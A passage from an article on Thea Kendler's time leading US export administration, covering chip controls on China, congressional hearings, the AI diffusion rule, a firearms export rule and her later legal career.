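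Export controls still only partly restricted China's supply of chipmaking equipment in June 2026, according to Senate testimony by Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who advocates tighter controls. He said China was buying enormous volumes of the equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and from American firms exporting from outside the United States.

### Whether the controls were working

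In May 2023 Kendler told senators that the bureau's actions "already are having an impact" and gave two examples. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. It had made no major advance beyond equipment for 90-nanometer chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, had stopped listing 14-nanometer production among the services on its website. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips, and 14 nanometers was the rule's cutoff for advanced processors.

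Three months later, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometer process, well past the cutoff. In December, Kendler repeated the two examples word for word to the House subcommittee.

They were poor evidence even before the phone appeared. A company can take a service off its website and still sell it. SMEE's difficulties suggested that China could not yet replace foreign lithography machines, but SMIC already owned some and could keep using them.

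The phone does not prove that the controls had failed, though. TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in mid-2022, before the rule existed, and the phone does not establish how many such chips SMIC could make, or at what cost. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in September 2023 that the government had no evidence that SMIC could make them at scale, which was a better defense of the controls than either of Kendler's examples.

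Later evidence supports the claim that China remained short of good AI chips. Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's latest still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had also said publicly that limited access to advanced chips was a major constraint.

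It is harder to say how much of this is due to the rules of 2022 and 2023. Feith's clearest example of success was the US and Dutch effort, begun in 2019, to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. He also argued that the controls had not caused China's drive for self-reliance, because it long predated them and had succeeded in industries without comparable controls, such as solar panels and batteries. That is a reasonable reply to the idea that lifting the controls would end the drive, but the controls may still have intensified it.

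A shortage of chips also does not cause an equal lag in AI. Feith himself complained that Chinese laboratories were training models on the output of American ones. He also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, around a third of the country's computing power for AI.

### The exchange with Senator Kennedy

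At the July 2024 hearing, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, questioned Kendler about chip smuggling. He asked why the government was allowing China to buy advanced Nvidia chips, and cited a Wall Street Journal investigation that had identified 70 distributors offering restricted chips to Chinese buyers. Some sold servers with eight chips for about $300,000. Kennedy also cited a median estimate of 12,500 smuggled chips, which he attributed to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

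Kendler said she could not speak to the estimate and that any diversion "would be a matter for export enforcement". She said her own office reviewed license applications and refused those inconsistent with national security. When she said BIS would add such sellers to the Entity List, Kennedy replied, "But you haven't done it yet." He asked repeatedly whether she had known about the distributors before that day. She answered that when controls are effective, illicit networks form to violate them, and offered to connect him with the enforcement team. He asked whether she talked to that team, and she said yes.

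Sherrod Brown, the committee's chair, ended the exchange by saying that he shared Kennedy's concerns and that they were one reason the bureau needed more money. Kennedy disagreed, saying the bureau needed people who talked to each other and knew how to use the internet.

Her answer about responsibility was correct, since investigating smugglers was the job of her counterpart, Axelrod, and smugglers don't apply for licenses. But the Entity List was a regulatory tool, and by her own account Commerce ran the four-department committee that decided on additions. Export Compliance Daily's *China's Evasion of Chip Controls Is 'Disturbing,' Senator Says* notes that Kennedy had already raised his concerns in a letter to Raimondo on 8 July. In January, with Kendler on the same panel, Kang had told the House that controlled chips were "popping up in Chinese companies", and suggested existing inventory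 as one reason. Kendler could have acknowledged the problem without discussing any investigation.

### Remote access and data centers

A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them by renting time on them in a Malaysian data center and sending its work there over the internet. Export controls traditionally apply when an item or technology moves, but in this case the chips stay where they are.

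In July 2024, Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Kendler whether BIS needed more authority to keep American technology from governments that abuse human rights. She said that expanded authority over remote access to data centers "would be helpful". She also asked for authority to bring in technical experts temporarily.

Two months later BIS created a program for data centers abroad, described in its *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). Once Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had approved an operator's application, American exporters could ship chips to it without a separate license for each sale. The departments could require physical security and cybersecurity measures, regular reports and on-site reviews. Kendler said in the announcement that operators committed to "the highest security standards"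 would get easier access to American technology. She presented the program as work with other departments, and Estevez also spoke in favor of it.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the China controls again. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the changes included a restriction on high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips need. In the BIS announcement, Kendler again gave military-civil fusion as the reason.

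### The AI diffusion framework

The administration's last big chip rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), dated 13 January 2025, extended the license requirement for advanced chips far beyond China, to a broad set of additional countries. The rule exempted certain allies and small orders from countries not under arms embargoes. Most other countries received an allocation. BIS would presume approval until exports to a country reached its allocation, and would then refuse further applications.

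The rule also split the data-center program into two authorizations. The first let a company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centers almost anywhere if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in that group of countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of their chips in the United States. The second covered data centers in specified locations, up to a set size.

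For the first time, BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It exempted models whose weights were widely available, and closed models less powerful than the most powerful of those.

Kendler had some part in preparing or presenting the framework, but it is unclear how much of it she designed. She signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice of a public briefing on it, and the bureau's web page on the rule lists one of her speeches among the related public statements. But the announcement quoted her deputy, Matt Borman, as acting assistant secretary. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the framework as the product of a broad process involving several agencies.

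### What the next administration kept and changed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration's new under secretary told BIS not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* describes the department's planned replacement, a framework for sharing AI technology with trusted partners. In June 2026 Feith said the administration had still not formally replaced the old rule.

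The delay apparently weakened one of the protections Kendler had described to Congress in 2023. According to Feith, the diffusion framework had absorbed the restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so when enforcement stopped, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could buy Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that these sales needed a license. The Biden administration had also issued a restriction on remote access in its final days. The new administration undid it without replacing it, and a bill to give BIS authority to restrict remote access was before the Senate in June 2026.

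The administration kept the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China but changed its position on less powerful ones. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, which fell below the 2023 thresholds but had fast memory that made it useful for running AI models at scale. It allowed the H20 again in July, and in December it approved sales of the more capable H200. Commerce then set fairly restrictive license terms, and no H200s had reached China by April 2026. Feith thought Beijing's reluctance might explain this as much as American policy did.

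## Disputes with Congress, departure and return to legal practice, 2023 to 2026

Republicans in Congress said Kendler's bureau approved too many exports to China and blocked too many exports of American guns. The complaint about China was behind Senator Kennedy's questions about smuggled chips. Kendler had to defend both policies in public, although other departments were also involved in them.

### The House report on BIS

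On 7 December 2023 Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a 90-day review of BIS. According to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), he concluded that the bureau had enabled "a virtually unrestricted flow of American technology" to companies under Communist Party control. The committee blamed this partly on the bureau's place inside the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote exports. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, told the committee's staff much the same.

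The staff relied heavily on approval rates. In the full report, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) posted in January, they wrote that BIS had approved nearly 90% of applications in 2021 to export items on its control list to China. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it approved licenses worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC, although both companies were on the Entity List. In the first three months of 2022, it denied only 8% of applications involving listed Chinese companies.

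Most of these figures predate Kendler's arrival. The dollar amounts are also a poor measure of actual trade, because a license sets a maximum and the exporter may ship much less. The staff put licensed exports of controlled items to all of China at just $1.5 billion in 2021, though that figure may leave out licensed sales of ordinary goods.

The 8% denial rate does fall within her tenure. In her prepared statement for a House hearing five days after the report came out, Kendler explained that many listed companies did not face a presumption of denial for everything. Their entries specified which items BIS would consider case by case, and exporters mostly applied to sell those. This plausibly explains the low denial rate, but it also supports one of the committee's complaints, that a listed company could still buy a good deal of American technology.

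McCaul's staff also objected that neither ECRA nor the EAR defined a presumption of denial. They described an application to sell controlled technology to a listed company that they said was involved in the repression in Xinjiang, the western Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Commerce and Defense supported approval, arguing that the sale was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State had concerns, but the sale went ahead. The staff wanted a presumption of denial to mean refusal in essentially every case, and wanted BIS to refuse all exports to China of items it controls for national security reasons.

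They also thought BIS listed companies too narrowly. The Treasury Department automatically extends its sanctions to any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, whereas BIS typically named individual affiliates. SenseTime, a Chinese maker of surveillance software, told investors that its listing had caused no "material adverse impact", and its lawyer concluded that the restrictions covered only the Beijing subsidiary.

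The staff also recommended that the Operating Committee decide every case by majority vote, which would have reduced Commerce's power over disputed licenses. The committee's decisions without agreement among the departments rose from 112 in fiscal year 2017 to 179 in fiscal year 2019. The chair, who comes from Commerce, went against the majority in 23 of the 179. The staff also argued that five days was too short a time to appeal a complicated case to the ACEP.

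The staff's criticism related most directly to Kendler's own promises on foundational technologies. Two years after she had pledged to make these a priority, the staff wrote, BIS had issued no foundational technology controls under the relevant section of ECRA. This is a fair criticism of that program, but the count understates what BIS had done about established technology, because it had by then restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools already in production.

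Part of the report concerned Axelrod's side of the bureau. McCaul complained that BIS was reluctant to penalize violators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023). The staff also objected to the terms for inspecting Chinese buyers. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* explains that American officials needed Beijing's approval for each check in China and had to conduct it within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years elsewhere.

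The committee did agree with Kendler that BIS had too few people, and McCaul proposed letting it charge fees for licenses to support enforcement.

### The Chinese forensic institute

The hearing took place on 12 December 2023 before the committee's oversight subcommittee, and Axelrod testified with her. Much of it concerned a police laboratory, the Institute of Forensic Science of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*, BIS had put the institute on the Entity List in May 2020 for complicity in the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The US government removed it in November 2023 in return for Chinese help against fentanyl, around the time President Biden met Xi Jinping in San Francisco.

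American officials wanted China to help by acting against Chinese companies that sold precursors, the chemicals Mexican drug cartels use to make fentanyl. Kendler said it had become clear that the listing was "inhibiting the counter narcotics action that we thought was necessary". She did not argue that the institute had changed its conduct. Axelrod was more explicit, saying that a removal could depend less on the listed party than on "other factors", as this one had. He said fentanyl was killing 100,000 people a year.

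Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, was dissatisfied with the answers and told Kendler, "Don't try to bullshit a bullshitter." He saw the removal as further evidence that BIS restricted exports to China in name only. *China’s Offer To Fight Fentanyl Market Dubious, House Foreign Affairs Chair Says*, an account by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which represents domestic producers, adds that neither official could tell the members which abuses the institute had committed or which products the listing had kept from it. Without knowing either, the government could hardly judge what harm the removal might do.

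Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, objected that the United States had given China what it wanted before seeing results, and he predicted that BIS would not relist the institute if the shipments continued. Axelrod replied that China had acted first and that some companies selling precursors had stopped operating. But when Moran asked for measurable evidence, Axelrod said it was too early to tell.

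Jason Crow of Colorado, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, tried to help by asking Kendler to confirm that the United States did not acquiesce to other countries' requests. "That's right," she answered, adding that officials had needed to weigh the human rights of Uyghurs against the fentanyl crisis. That explanation is easier to defend than her claim that the United States did not acquiesce, since by her own account China had made the removal a condition of its help and the United States had met it. With so many people dying, that may have been a good bargain, but it weakened the Entity List by giving Beijing reason to think that it could negotiate a listing away without any change in the conduct that had led to it.

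Kendler could not have removed the institute from the list on her own. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy each have a vote on the End-User Review Committee, which can add a party by majority vote but needs all four departments to agree to remove one. She told the members of Congress that the departments had agreed unanimously before Biden met Xi, and that the President had not been involved. WTTL traced the bargain to the Justice and Homeland Security departments, whose agencies handle drug cases.

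Commerce has one of the committee's four votes, but it also chairs the committee, and McCaul's staff wrote that only the chair can bring a listing to a vote. The department therefore had to be willing to let the removal proceed. Neither account of the hearing identifies who cast Commerce's vote or who first proposed the removal.

### The firearms rule

Commerce also licenses exports of most American-made firearms, while the State Department keeps control of fully automatic weapons and other military arms. In October 2023 BIS began a 90-day pause on issuing many of its firearms licenses. Tim Scott and Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, were already questioning a plan to move these licenses to a new division, the Office of Embargoes and Human Rights. The Senate Banking Committee's *Scott, Colleagues Demand Answers Over Biden Administration’s Unprecedented Pause* presented Scott's inquiries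 as a defense of a lawful industry against a "restrictive progressive agenda".

At the December hearing, Kendler said the pause affected only commercial buyers outside close partner countries. Applications for Israel, Ukraine and NATO countries continued, and she said BIS was still processing about 75% of its firearms applications by value. She argued that ECRA requires the bureau to consider regional stability, and that gun violence was undermining it in parts of the Western Hemisphere.

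The rule that followed took effect on 30 May 2024. It was an interim final rule, so BIS could enforce it before reviewing all the public comments. It set a presumption of denial for sales to non-government buyers, such as gun shops, in 36 countries that the State Department had designated as high-risk. Kendler said the aim was to keep lawfully exported guns from criminals, gangs, cartels and terrorists. The Center for American Progress' *CAP Joined by National Security and Gun Violence Prevention Advocates* (2024) announced a letter in which the think tank and 34 other organizations asked Congress to protect the rule.

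Scott confronted her about the policy at the Senate Banking Committee hearing on 25 July 2024. He said it would cost the American firearms industry $500 million a year, did nothing for national security and appeared to be "political targeting". He cited M.G. Suber & Associates, a small minority-owned business in South Carolina. He said that Commerce had revoked more than $71 million worth of the company's export licenses, causing it to default on contracts, and that suppliers in China, Brazil and the Czech Republic had filled the orders.

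He then read aloud from several denials of licenses for sales to the police and armed forces of Ecuador, repeating with some sarcasm the reason given in each, that refusal was "in furtherance of world peace". Kendler's office had not issued these denials. The regulation Scott cited is part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, and the hearing record lists a State Department denial document among its attachments. Scott also described the "International Trade Association" as under her leadership, apparently meaning the International Trade Administration, a separate part of Commerce that she did not run.

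Kendler did not point out either mistake. She said that the bureau's focus was national security, "full stop", and that she could not discuss one company's affairs in public. She then explained that the presumption of denial did not cover sales to governments. Scott replied by repeating his examples of the Ecuadorian police, the Ecuadorian military and the Colombian military.

She was right about what the rule covered, and her distinction should have redirected that part of Scott's complaint to the State Department. But Scott had also accused Commerce of revoking existing licenses, which a State Department refusal cannot explain. She did not address that accusation, his estimate of the industry's losses, or his request for evidence that any of the company's guns had been diverted. His evidence of a political motive was thin, because he showed only that the policy had hurt gun exporters, and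 a government trying to keep guns from cartels would also hurt some of them.

Under the next administration, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas joined Senator Mike Lee, Representative Mark Green and 86 other Republicans in asking the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to rescind the rule (Office of Sen. Roger Marshall, *Senator Marshall Joins Senator Lee, Congressman Green, and 86 GOP Colleagues*). Commerce eliminated the enhanced controls within 17 months of the rule's taking effect. In a letter to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 27 October, the Office of Rep. Stanton (2025) called the reversal alarming and warned that criminals and terrorists would find it easier to get assault weapons.

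### Departure and Mayer Brown

Kendler left Commerce in January 2025, apparently at least a week before the change of administration. Borman was already acting in her place when BIS announced the AI diffusion framework. She was a political appointee, and the incoming president would ordinarily have replaced her.

On 22 April 2025 Mayer Brown announced that Kendler had joined its Washington office as a partner and would lead its export controls and sanctions practice with Tamer Soliman, who had known her for nearly 25 years. Aiysha Hussain, her former senior policy adviser at BIS, joined as a partner at the same time. In the announcement, Kendler discussed the practice she hoped to build but did not discuss policy.

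The firm described Kendler as the senior BIS official leading policy on all dual-use export controls, which is generous because Estevez outranked her for most of her tenure. It said Hussain had "led the development and drafting of artificial intelligence technology regulations". By that account, much of the detailed work on those rules took place in Kendler's immediate office, though the firm didn't specify which rules Hussain drafted. Law firms have good reason to make new partners' government work sound important, so these descriptions need support from other sources.

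According to Mayer Brown's profile of Kendler, she advises clients on complying with export controls and sanctions and on related investigations. One of the firm's leaders expected her arrival to help technology and AI clients especially. Companies in those industries had to follow the chip rules she had defended before Congress.

Section 207 of the federal criminal code limits what she can do for such clients as a former official. For one year after she left, it barred her from contacting the Commerce Department on a client's behalf to seek official action. For two years, it bars her from representing clients before the government in specific cases, such as a company's license application, that were pending under her responsibility during her last year in office. The bar is permanent for cases in which she took a personal and substantial part. These limits apply to dealings with the government,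 so she could advise clients privately from the start. A general regulation such as the October 2022 chip rule does not count as a specific case, and she may explain it to the companies it affects.

### Nominees for her old post

In February 2025, President Trump nominated Landon Heid, a former congressional staffer, to succeed her. The Senate Banking Committee approved him 13 to 11 along party lines on 6 May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized him for refusing to rule out lifting controls on Russia.

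In his written answers, Heid said the United States had been too slow to respond to changing technology, and he wanted BIS to update its controls more often. He also wanted to keep China from using advanced American AI technology remotely, a gap Kendler had sought more authority to close. They differed more on allies. Heid promised early talks with them, but he was more willing than Kendler had been to have the United States act alone and then press them to match its controls. He favored considering tariffs against countries whose companies took sales that American firms had given up.

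Fourteen months after the committee backed Heid, it was considering a different nominee, Abby Warren. She was the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology and had worked in the Senate and the federal courts. In her *Opening Statement of Abby Warren* (2026) at the hearing on 23 July 2026, she promised "effective and enforceable" controls and close work with Congress and allies. IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026) reported her pledge to keep the most advanced American technology from aiding adversaries' armed forces.

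Scott, who now chaired the committee, told her that her decisions would affect small businesses and American competitiveness as well as national security, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott* (2026). The Senate had apparently not voted on her nomination by early December 2026.
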